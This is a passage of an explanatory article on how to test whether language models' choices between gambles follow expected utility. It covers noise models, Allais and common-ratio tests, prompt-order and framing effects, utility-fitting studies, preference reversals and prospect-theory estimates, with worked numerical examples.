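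In the common-ratio problem, the long-odds question cuts every chance of winning in the certainty question to a quarter. Suppose a model is more likely to pick the safer option, B, the better B is:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here d is the expected utility of B minus that of A, on a scale set by how noisy the model is. If d is 2 in the certainty question, the model picks B 88% of the time. Cutting the probabilities to a quarter also cuts d to a quarter, so d is 0.5 in the long-odds question and the share falls to 62%. If the tester pairs answers from separate sessions, the pairs divide as follows:

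| Certainty question | Long-odds question | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | B | 55% |
| B | A | 33% |
| A | B | 7% |
| A | A | 5% |

About 40% of the pairs look like violations, and the usual human pattern is more than four times as common as its reverse. Yet the model assigns B a higher value than A in both questions.

Sampling an answer letter at temperature 1 follows this formula exactly, with d as the gap between the scores of the two letters. It is an assumption that this gap is proportional to the difference in expected utility. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles d, which raises the shares to 98% and 73%. The human pattern then makes up 26% of pairs and its reverse 1%, so a lower temperature reduces the noise but makes the remaining noise more lopsided.

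Noise can also enter through the utility function. Suppose a model's caution varies between sessions, but it always maximises expected utility under its current utility function. Each function implies the same answer to both questions, so the share choosing B is the same in both. If that share is 75%, the human pattern and its reverse each make up 19% of pairs. This kind of noise may describe reasoning models better, since much of their randomness enters before the final letter.

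### Paired choices against paired valuations

Economists have argued since 2024 about how much of the human evidence is noise. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing the two choices with two valuations, the amounts s and t from the improved Allais test. Receiving s for sure is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and a 25% chance of t is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. In an experiment with 900 people, they found no systematic difference between s and t of the kind a taste for certainty would produce. They also gave the same people paired choices and showed how noise could produce the usual pattern in people without that taste.

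Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, using a method with weaker assumptions about noise.

Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid defended paired choices in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, but with a stricter criterion for rejecting expected utility. Their weak test rejects it if the share choosing B differs between the questions, while their strong test rejects it only if the majority choice differs. The noisy model above fails the weak test because its shares differ (88% and 62%), but passes the strong test because both are above half.

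They also showed that average valuations can mislead. If u(x) = √x, s and t should both be $2,560. Adding symmetric noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the expected utility of each gamble leaves both medians at $2,560, but raises the average of s to $2,585 and the average of t to $2,960. The average of t rises more because scaling the probabilities down to a quarter makes the same noise four times as large relative to utility. A tester who compared averages would wrongly conclude that the agent has a preference for certainty.

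A sign test avoids this by checking whether s is above t in half of the pairs. Correlated errors can bias it, but separate sessions should keep a model's errors independent. The table shows how each test performs under the two kinds of noise.

| Test | What expected utility predicts | Noise in the value of each option | Utility function varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak choice test | Equal shares choose B | Biased | Unbiased |
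| Strong choice test | The majority choice is the same | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Average valuations | The averages of s and t are equal | Biased | Unbiased |
| Sign of the difference | s is above t in half of the pairs | Unbiased if errors are independent | Unbiased |

Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied both choice tests to 143 earlier experiments on people. The common-ratio effect appeared in 79% of them under the weak test and 41% under the strong test, while 7% showed the reverse effect. In the paired choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, the common-ratio effect and its reverse each appeared in 10% of cases under the strong test.

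The choice of amounts may explain part of this gap. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser who distorts probabilities as prospect theory describes, and gave it 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. It switched in only 383 of them, and in all of those the sure amount was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's expected value. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues also varied the amounts and probabilities in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), and found patterns in people's choices that the leading alternatives to expected utility do not predict. A language model that passes with one set of amounts may therefore fail with another.

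The strong test can mistake noise for a violation if the errors favour one option. Bhatia and Loomes (2017) showed that noise in a person's preferences can combine with noise in their responses to make an expected-utility maximiser appear to distort probabilities. The test also misses a mild preference for certainty that lowers the share choosing B, but not below half.

Valuations also depend on the units people answer in. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries in four formats, two using amounts of money and two using chances of winning. One pair was a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. On average, people valued the 2% chance more when they answered in money and the 20% chance more when they answered in probabilities. Shubatt and Yang concluded that a single valuation is a poor measure of risk aversion, but that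 the difference between two valuations is informative if both are equally hard to make, as they are for s and t.

For a language model, the best approach is to estimate s and t from choices at many different amounts, as in the reduction test. Like the strong test, this checks whether options tied in one question are also tied in the other. It also avoids averaging stated prices and shows how large a violation is.

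### Order, wording and format

Ge and colleagues measured how much a model's choices depend on the way a prompt presents a gamble. Their 20 models and 360 human subjects faced three pairs of options:

| A | B | Higher expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | A, by 0.36 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | A, by 500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | B, by 0.1 |

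The study presented each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with three different requests for an explanation. It also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of past payoffs. Each model answered the resulting 324 questions ten times at temperature 1. The pairs cannot reveal an Allais violation, because the study included only one half of each Allais problem.

The models fell into a reasoning group and a conversational group. Among the frontier models, choices correlated above 0.8 within each group and usually at about 0.6 or lower across the groups. Neither group chose much like people did. The closest frontier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated at 0.42 with the human choices. The split persisted when Ge and colleagues reworded the opening of the prompt for eight of the models.

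Unlike the conversational models, reasoning models gave nearly the same answers whichever option came first, and people were closer to the reasoning models. An order effect can make a model fail even the strong test. Suppose the noisy model from earlier picks the first option in 30% of runs, and the tester always lists A first. The share choosing B falls to 62% in the certainty question and 44% in the long-odds question, so the majority appears to switch from B to A. If each option comes first in half of the runs, the shares are 77% and 59%, and the model passes.

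Conversational models also responded more strongly than reasoning models or people to the change from gains to losses. Ge and colleagues counted a model as consistent if it reversed its choice when gains became losses, as an expected-value maximiser would. Expected utility theory does not require this reversal, because a risk-averse chooser may prefer a sure gain of 3,500 to an 80% chance of gaining 5,000 and also prefer a sure loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000.

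A test of wording alone must keep the final amounts and their probabilities the same. For example, one prompt can offer the model a choice between $3,500 for sure and an 80% chance of $5,000. In a separate session, the model starts with $5,000 and chooses between losing $1,500 for sure and a 20% chance of losing all of it. The two choices lead to the same final amounts with the same probabilities, so a model that cares only about final amounts would answer both the same way.

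In Payne's scenarios, five models chose among three options with equal expected values. In a scenario about a sports final, they chose the safest option 89% of the time when the game was tied and the riskiest 86% of the time when the team was behind. In a scenario about changing careers, the models were more cautious when facing a loss. These effects disappeared when Payne gave two of the models a purely mathematical version.

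The sports result is weak evidence of a bias. The losing team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, so a half-point improvement would barely have helped, and a coach who wanted to win had good reason to gamble. The two versions differed in the situation they described as well as in their wording.

In Ge and colleagues' study, most models' choices came closer to expected value when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation than when it asked only for a letter. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved conversational models away from expected value again. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, barely changed. The study did not compare explaining before choosing with explaining afterwards. A model that writes the letter first cannot use the explanation to choose it, so a tester should fix which comes first.

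The largest changes came from replacing stated probabilities with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. The choices of all the frontier models moved away from expected value, with a small shift for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, a larger one for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a very large one for the conversational models. Smaller open reasoning models also changed a lot. People's choices moved towards expected value.

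Some of this change may come from the histories. Ge and colleagues drew them at random, and a list of 20 draws from a 10% chance contains no wins 12% of the time. A model can respond sensibly to such a list and still make choices that don't fit the underlying probabilities. Even 100 draws are too few to reliably distinguish a 33% chance from a 34% chance. The tester can remove this problem by building lists whose proportions exactly match the probabilities. A history also requires the model to estimate the probabilities, so it is no longer choosing between lotteries with known odds.

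### Memorised problems and how to replace them

The common-ratio problem with $3,000 and $4,000 appears throughout the literature on decision making, usually with most people's answers and an explanation of why those answers violate expected utility. A model that has learned this material could repeat the human answers and appear to violate the independence axiom, or it could remember the explanation and give consistent answers. Its answers would not show how it would choose between unfamiliar lotteries in either case.

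Changing the numbers in a published problem is a simple way to check for memorised answers. For example, the certainty question could offer a 73% chance of $5,870 or $4,210 for sure, and the long-odds question a 21.9% chance of $5,870 or a 30% chance of $4,210. If a model switches options between the two questions with the published amounts, but not in several new versions with similar expected values, its original answers were probably memorised.

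A model may still recognise the structure. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, developed a way to find violations with less familiar structures. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of lotteries. One algorithm searches for sets of predicted choices that no utility function can explain. One part of it proposes lotteries that are hard to fit, and the other looks for the utility function that best fits the predicted choices. A second algorithm starts with one pair of lotteries and changes it in ways that should not affect an expected-utility maximiser's choice, until the network predicts a different choice.

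These searches produced 881 violations using lotteries with two prizes each. In 753 of them, the network simply predicted that people would choose a dominated option. The other 128 involved a switch between two choices, as in this example:

- First choice: $6.71 for sure, or an 87% chance of $8.64 and a 13% chance of $5.72.
- Second choice: an 89% chance of $6.71 and an 11% chance of $6.44, or a 66% chance of $8.64 and a 34% chance of $5.72.

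The second choice makes both options worse, but the risky one loses more, so an expected-utility maximiser who takes the safe option first must take it again. Someone who takes the risky option first can choose either one next without violating expected utility. In the first choice, the risky option is worth $8.26 on average, which is more than the sure amount, so a model that calculates expected value will take it and the item cannot reveal a violation. The tester should raise the sure amount towards $8.26 before using the item.

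Another type of generated item tests a different assumption:

- First choice: $7.17 for sure, or a 78% chance of $8.98 and a 22% chance of $6.71.
- Second choice: a 55% chance of $8.04 and a 45% chance of $7.17, or a 51% chance of $8.98 and a 49% chance of $6.71.

Here the option containing $7.17 improves and the other gets worse. Anyone who takes the $7.17 and then switches violates transitivity or dominance, whether or not they satisfy independence, so this item tests probabilistic sophistication as well as expected utility. Of the 128 switches, 72 were of this type.

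Mullainathan and Rambachan tested 60 generated items on about 1,000 people. For the item types with reported pooled rates, violation rates were between 7% and 11%, similar to those for the classic problems in recent studies with real payments. Random errors could explain many of these violations. For the type in the last example, this would typically require people to pick the wrong option about 14% of the time.

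The network learned from human choices, so its items target human weaknesses. A tester could find a language model's weaknesses by training the network on that model's choices. The published examples may now be in newer models' training data, so a tester should generate new ones.

### When a prompt reports what most people chose

In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih studied how reports of human behaviour affect models. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people preferred one of two invented currencies, such as 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The prompt also stated that the currencies traded one for one, so these choices did have an expected value, contrary to the description in the Allais section.

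The models then chose between a sure payment and a lottery that paid 10 units in one currency or the other. When the sure payment was also 10 units, in 37.5% of runs the models took it if it was in the popular currency but not otherwise. This fell to 17% of runs when the sure payment was only 5 units and taking it meant giving up half of the expected value.

In another version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. They took the larger amount, so the choice doesn't show which currency they liked. The effect was still about as large.

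Yechiam and Tarabeih also told both models about a fictitious experiment in which people could bet on coin tosses to win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Both models rejected more bets when the participants had been cautious about losses. The number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made no significant difference.

Abstracts of scientific papers had a similar effect. GPT-4o gave losses 1.79 times the weight of gains when given the abstract of a review that found strong loss aversion, and 1.04 times when given one that found almost none. Without an abstract, the figure was 1.09. However, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the model may have been following that instruction.

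These experiments put the human choices in the prompt, so they do not show how strongly a model responds to choices it remembers from training. A tester can look for this by asking the model in a separate session whether it recognises a problem and what most people choose. Adding the majority choice to a new problem would then show how far such knowledge could move the model's answer. Yechiam and Tarabeih also found that having GPT-4o answer all the coin-toss questions together was a partial remedy, since the reported behaviour then affected only the bet with equal gains and losses.

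### A procedure for a credible test

The following procedure applies to a common-ratio test. The tester should write down the items, exclusions and pass mark before the first run.

1. Fresh items. Write at least ten pairs of questions with new amounts and probabilities. Keep the sure amount within 20% of the gamble's expected value, and near the point where the model switches. Include the published version only for comparison.
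2. Paraphrases. Write five wordings of each item, keep the wording the same in both halves, and score each wording separately. Pooling can create a false violation. If two wordings give the shares from the noise example (88% and 62%) and a third gives 0% and 12%, the averages are 59% and 45%, although the model is consistent within every wording.
3. Order. List each option first in half of the runs, and report the results for each order.
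4. Repetitions. Run each question 150 times in each wording, in separate sessions. With only ten runs, a model that picks B 62% of the time will pick it four times or fewer in about 13% of tests, and so appear to prefer A. With 150 runs, this almost never happens. Each item then needs 1,500 runs.
5. Dominance check. Include easy questions, such as a 25% chance of $3,000 against a 20% chance of $3,000, and close ones, such as a 21% chance of $4,000 against a 20% chance. Errors on the easy questions suggest that the model is misreading the prompt. Errors only on the close ones suggest noise in the value of each option, which makes the weak test unreliable. A model whose utility function varies but always prefers more money would get both right.
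6. Threshold. Count a violation in one wording only if the 95% interval for the share choosing B is entirely above 50% in one question and entirely below it in the other. An indifferent model meets this condition by luck about once in 800 tests. Count the item as a violation if at least four of the five wordings show the same switch. If either interval includes 50%, treat that wording as inconclusive, and estimate s and t to look for a smaller effect.

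## Measuring how well one utility function fits a model's choices

The procedure above tests whether a model violates expected utility in one pair of questions. Another approach is to collect many choices, find the utility function that best predicts them and measure its prediction error. This suits a nearly consistent model because it shows how far the model departs from expected utility. But the result depends heavily on which questions the fit includes, and a function that predicts one kind of answer well may fail on another.

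### Estimating utilities from pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this approach to 23 language models available by early 2025. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Each prompt presented two events as observations about the state of the world and asked the model to answer "A" or "B" to show which implied state it would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each event.

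They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an event varies randomly from one choice to the next. The utility of event x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the chooser picks whichever event has the higher utility at that moment. The chance of picking x over y is therefore:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 0.5 and each variance is 0.5, the chooser picks x 69% of the time. The researchers fitted the means and variances to best match the recorded frequencies. The 500 events form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of these pairs, concentrating on events that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

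The fitted utilities predicted the answers of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. Preference cycles, which violate transitivity, fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The charts use scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, in place of model size, so they show a trend with capability rather than size.

Neither result tests expected utility. An accurate fit to pairwise choices shows that a model ranks events consistently, but a consistent chooser can still violate independence. For example, the chooser from the Allais section that discounts uncertain chances by 10% has a perfectly stable ranking of lotteries. Accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. Easy pairs raise the score, since almost any chooser prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike.

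Averaging over both orders can also hide a position effect, as in the urn tests, because the fit treats a model that always answers "A" as indifferent between every pair of events. Mazeika and colleagues defend this reading because a chooser with no preference that is forced to answer may well pick "A" every time, but a model that ignores the content of the options would do the same.

### Comparing a lottery with its outcomes

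To test expected utility directly, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list of options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a separate utility, U(L), to each lottery L, based on how often the model preferred it to other options. Under expected utility, U(L) should equal the average utility of the lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The average absolute gap between the two was smaller for more capable models.

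A similar trend held for events with unstated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of wins by individual candidates. Across models, the size of the gap between these two values on such events correlated with MMLU score at −0.68. A gap could come from the probabilities as well as the utilities, since the prompt gives neither.

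A model can have a small average gap and still commit Allais violations. Suppose $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0. The chooser with the 10% discount gives an even chance of $100 a utility of 0.45 instead of 0.5, and a 10% chance a utility of 0.09 instead of 0.1. These gaps are small, but the same discount makes this chooser fail both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. The average also ignores whether each gap is positive or negative, so it cannot distinguish a consistent dislike of risk-taking from random error. Weaker models give noisier answers, which may explain part of the trend.

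A large gap doesn't prove a violation either. The scale of the Thurstonian fit comes from how often the model's choice between the same two options varies, whereas the scale of expected utility comes from choices between lotteries, so the two can differ. Suppose a chooser maximises expected utility with u(x) = √x. The table shows the results the fit would give if noise affected each option's utility, and if it instead affected each option's certainty equivalent in dollars.

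| Where the noise enters | $0 | $100 | Even chance of $100 or $0 | Average of the two outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Certainty equivalent | 0 | 100 | 25 | 50 |

The second chooser appears to violate expected utility, although it maximises the same function as the first. A tester can avoid this problem by estimating utilities from choices between some lotteries, as in the Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam example, and using them to predict choices between others.

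### Criticism of the wording

In the most widely discussed result, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get this figure, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of saving N people from each country, fitted a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b for each, and found the numbers of people at which two countries' curves gave equal utility.

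With this method, a modest change in the fitted utilities can greatly change the reported exchange rate. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is exp(d/a), so halving d reduces a rate of 10 to about 3.2.

Critics objected that the prompt can be read as a question about which news someone would rather hear. Someone who hears that a patient in Nigeria has recovered from malaria learns mostly that one more person is well. The same news from the United States also suggests that malaria may be spreading there, so a person who values both lives equally could still prefer the report from Nigeria.

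One critic reran part of the experiment with the original code but changed the prompt so that each option described both the people saved and the people who would die. For example, one option might save 600 Christians while 500 Muslims died, and the other would save the 500 Muslims while the 600 Christians died. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities. The critic also found that the fitted utility function sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, which is more likely an estimation error than a real preference.

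The first author replied that the original prompts described people "who would otherwise die", which already implied that the model could save only one group. The team had also tested different phrasings and found similar results. But the author agreed that the models had no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

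This exchange leaves the evidence for consistent rankings mostly intact but weakens any claim about the size of the utilities. Expected utility depends on those sizes, so if rewording the question changes how much better one outcome is than another, a small lottery gap under one wording is weak evidence about choices under a different one.

### Helzner's sensitivity measure

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, starts from the opposite end. The method assumes that an agent has subjective probabilities and utilities, and estimates how reliably its choices follow them. The chance of choosing option r is:

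P(r) = exp(α·V(r)) / Σ exp(α·V(j))

V(r) is the subjective expected utility of option r, and the sum is over all the available options. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The sensitivity α is zero for an agent that chooses at random, and grows without limit as the agent approaches always choosing the best option. For two options, the formula is the same as the noise formula from the last section, with d equal to α times the difference in expected utility. If that difference is 0.05, the agent picks the better option 73% of the time when α is 20 and 99% of the time when α is 100.

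Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, on two tasks: choosing which of several insurance claims to send for investigation, and choosing among gambles on urns that paid between $0 and $3. Each task used 30 items, and each problem offered two to four of them. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures and saw every problem three times in different orders.

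*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), a report on GPT-4o's urn choices, describes the 30 gambles. Eight stated the number of balls of every colour, 12 gave only limits for some colours, and ten gave the number for one colour and left the mix of the others unknown.

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more random, so α should fall. The table shows the estimated change in α for each one-point rise in temperature, with 90% intervals.

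| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

On the urn gambles, GPT-4o's α fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. For two gambles that differ by 0.02 in expected utility, this drop lowers the model's chance of picking the better one from 90% to 74%.

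Both Claude results are inconclusive. Helzner calculated that the insurance test could reliably detect only a slope of about −36 or steeper, so it would probably have missed even an effect as large as GPT-4o's. Claude was also not tested above temperature 1.0, and much of the evidence for GPT-4o's decline on the urn task comes from temperature 1.5. On that task, the probability that GPT-4o's α was higher at temperature 0 than at 1.0 was only 0.79, but the probability that it was higher at 0 than at 1.5 was 0.98.

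The estimates don't show that either model maximises expected utility. Before choosing, each model wrote an assessment of each item, and Helzner converted these texts into 32 numbers per item for the statistical fit. With only 30 items, the fit can assign almost any probabilities to any item, limited mainly by the tester's starting assumptions. It doesn't use the number of balls in each urn. A high α therefore shows that a model ranks the items consistently, but not that it multiplies the right probabilities by stable utilities.

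For the same reason, this method cannot test for ambiguity aversion. The Ellsberg argument works because the chances of red and black in one urn must add up to 1, but Helzner's fit gives each gamble its own probabilities over payoffs and doesn't require the chances of the two colours to add up. If a model avoids bets on the unknown urn for both colours, the fit can give each of those bets a 40% chance of winning and keep α high. If the fit can't explain the avoidance this way, α falls and the choices are counted as noise. Helzner notes that a real test would need a formula, such as maxmin expected utility, with a separate term for attitudes to ambiguity.

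In Helzner's simulations, doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 reduced the typical error in α by 27%. Replacing half of those 50 choices with gambles on known probabilities made no detectable difference to α and barely improved the estimates of utility. A tester who wants to know the utilities themselves will need far more choices or more carefully selected gambles.

### When choices and prices disagree

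Both of these studies fitted one kind of answer. A preregistered 2026 experiment compared two kinds, using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each of its 28 main pairs of gambles had a safer bet, with a good chance of a small prize, and a long shot, with a smaller chance of a bigger prize. A pair in the same range would be an 80% chance of $8 and a 20% chance of $32, which both have an expected value of $6.40.

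In separate sessions, each model chose between the two bets, gave a selling price for the safer bet, and gave one for the long shot. A consistent chooser should put a higher price on the bet it prefers. The experimenter repeated each question ten times, in three prompt formats and at the lowest and highest reasoning settings. Including eight pairs in which one bet dominated the other, the experiment took 25,920 calls.

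The inconsistency rate is the chance that a randomly drawn choice disagrees with a randomly drawn pair of prices. Let c be the share of sessions in which the model chooses the safer bet, and v the chance that it prices the safer bet higher, counting each tie as half. Then:

inconsistency rate = c·(1 − v) + (1 − c)·v

The first term covers cases where the model chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher, and the second covers cases where it chooses the long shot but prices the safer bet higher. If c is 80% and v is 35%, the rate is 0.52 + 0.07, or 59%.

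In the main prompt format, the average rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The first figure looks dramatic, but a model that answered every question at random would have a rate of 50%. To deal with this, the experimenter also calculated a lower bound:

lower bound = |c − v|

This is the smallest share of disagreements that any pairing of the answers could produce. If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, at least 45% of the choices must conflict with the prices. For a model that answers at random, c and v are both 50%, so the true bound is zero, but with ten repetitions chance alone would produce an average bound of somewhat under 20%. The observed bounds were 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest, so random answering cannot explain the result.

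| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The inconsistency rate fell by about 18 points between the settings, while the bound fell by only 7 points. More reasoning seems to have removed a lot of random disagreement but left most of the gap between choices and prices. All four models became more consistent at the highest setting, with Claude improving the most and GPT-5.5 the least. They were rarely inconsistent on the pairs with a dominant bet, so they could evidently compare bets when one was better in every respect.

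The bound does not rule out every kind of noise. Suppose a model slightly prefers the safer bet and chooses it 95% of the time, but prices the bets so erratically that it gives the safer one the higher price only 60% of the time. The bound is 35%, and most of the disagreements run in the usual direction, even though the model favours the safer bet in most of its choices and most of its prices. A stricter test, similar to the strong test for Allais problems, would count a reversal only when c is clearly above 50% and v is clearly below it, or the other way round.

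The inconsistency runs in the same direction as the one psychologists found in people in the 1970s. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the dollar amounts. Models may also have learned the pattern from published examples, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### One good fit for each format

A model can fit expected utility perfectly both when it chooses between bets and when it prices them, yet rank the bets in opposite orders. Suppose it uses u(x) = √x when it chooses and u(x) = x² when it sets a price. The table shows the certainty equivalents of the two example bets under each function.

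| Format | Utility function | 80% chance of $8 | 20% chance of $32 | Bet ranked higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | √x | $5.12 | $1.28 | Safer bet |
| Selling price | x² | $7.16 | $14.31 | Long shot |

A tester who collected only choices or only prices would find no misfit. The misfit appears when the function fitted to one kind of data is used to predict the other. This example is exaggerated, but much smaller differences between the two functions would still reverse the ranking of these bets.

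*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* made this kind of comparison with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. To build the map of preferences described in the Allais section, the researchers repeatedly offered the model two gambles, kept the one it chose and replaced the other with a random new one. Over 3,000 choices, the gambles the model most preferred stayed in play longest. The researchers also asked the model for its certainty equivalents for the same gambles. The two methods produced visibly different maps, and the one based on choices was more detailed.

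The heights of the two maps need not match, because one records how often a gamble survives and the other records dollar amounts, but gambles of equal value should lie along the same lines in both. The researchers compared the maps only by eye, so they did not measure how much of the difference came from noise or smoothing. Both maps did capture something real about the model, because the researchers used each one to find a matching pattern in the model's internal activity, and strengthening or weakening that pattern made the model's choices more or less risky.

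Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the Thurstonian fit on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The options were policy proposals and numbers of lives saved among different nationalities, religions and animal species. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. In most of these questions, though, a model that simply favoured saving more lives would also be easy to predict.

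The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and the other with an outcome it had ranked low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promises.

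Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Urging a model to do well raised the share to 76.8%, so the models could write better entries and the judges could tell the difference. A model might still have a coherent utility function and ignore the promise because it does not believe in the sponsor. But the result does not support the idea that the fitted utilities guide what a model does outside the original questions.

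### What prospect-theory fits add

A fit that allows only expected utility cannot show what kind of departure it has missed. Prospect theory includes a term for distorted probabilities, so its estimate can indicate the direction as well as the size. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted a version with three parameters:

- σ sets the curvature of the value function, which is x^σ for a gain of x.
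- λ multiplies the value of losses, so a chooser with λ above 1 weighs them more heavily than gains.
- γ sets how the chooser distorts a probability p, using the weight w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, w(p) equals p and the chooser maximises expected utility over gains and losses. The distance of γ from 1 therefore measures how far the chooser departs from expected utility in a way that the curvature of the utility function cannot explain.

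Wang and colleagues gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries and asked about each pair 256 times. The fits for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were too poor to use. The estimates for two newer models were very different from each other:

| | σ | λ | γ | Weight on a 10% chance | Weight on a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in an earlier study | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | 17% | 77% |
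| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 14% | 84% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.1% | 82% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave too much weight to small probabilities, though less than people do, while GPT-5-Mini almost ignored them. Both models were prompted not to calculate expected values, so these results do not describe how either would normally choose. The fit for each model was also only about a fifth better than guessing, on a standard measure based on the likelihood of the observed choices. A fit that is acceptable by the usual criteria can therefore leave most of a model's behaviour unexplained.

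The researchers then replaced the numbers with phrases such as "highly likely". To choose phrases that roughly matched the original odds, they first measured what probability each model seemed to attach to each phrase. Estimates of σ stayed fairly stable for most models, but λ and γ changed more. Some of this change may reflect imperfect matches or a tendency to avoid vague odds, so it is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a change between two exact formats.

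In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a different distortion in a betting game. A coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bet part of their points on the box's colour. The five models tested, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, almost always picked the more common colour. The fit suggested that all five exaggerated high probabilities and understated low ones, more than the human players did.

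This estimate needs care because always picking the more common colour is the best way to win, but in a fit that consistency may look like a distorted view of the odds. The bets are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini staked about 90% of their points whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1, which is close to what an expected-value maximiser would do.

### Testing a fit on a different kind of question

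The most useful check is to fit a utility function to one set of gambles and predict choices in another set with different probabilities. Suppose a tester offers the chooser with the 10% discount only even chances of a prize or nothing. It values each of these gambles at 45% of the prize. An expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = x^0.868 does the same, so that function fits the data perfectly. It fails as soon as the chances change:

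| Chance of winning $100 | Actual certainty equivalent | Prediction from the fit to even chances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $9.00 | $7.05 |
| 50% | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| 90% | $81.00 | $88.57 |

The tester should hold back whole ranges of probability and a second response format, such as selling prices. Holding back a random tenth of the even-chance gambles would not reveal the problem, because the fitted function would predict those perfectly too. Reporting the errors in dollars makes them comparable across utility functions, which can have different scales.

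It also helps to run the same analysis on simulated answers from an expected-utility maximiser and from the chooser with the 10% discount, adding as much noise as the language model shows. If an expected-utility function fits both sets of simulated answers equally well, the questions cannot distinguish the two choosers, and a good fit to the language model's answers is not evidence that the model maximises expected utility.

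## Testing agents whose choices have consequences

A utility function that predicts a model's answers about new gambles may not predict what an agent built on that model does. An agent calls tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and keeps a record of its earlier steps in its prompt. It seldom receives a list of probabilities, so before it takes on a coding job, for instance, it has to judge how likely its code is to work. Its earlier wins, losses and statements can also influence each choice, whereas a questionnaire can avoid this by asking every question in a new session. And a loss leaves the agent with less money or time, so the same offer may be a different problem after the loss than before it.

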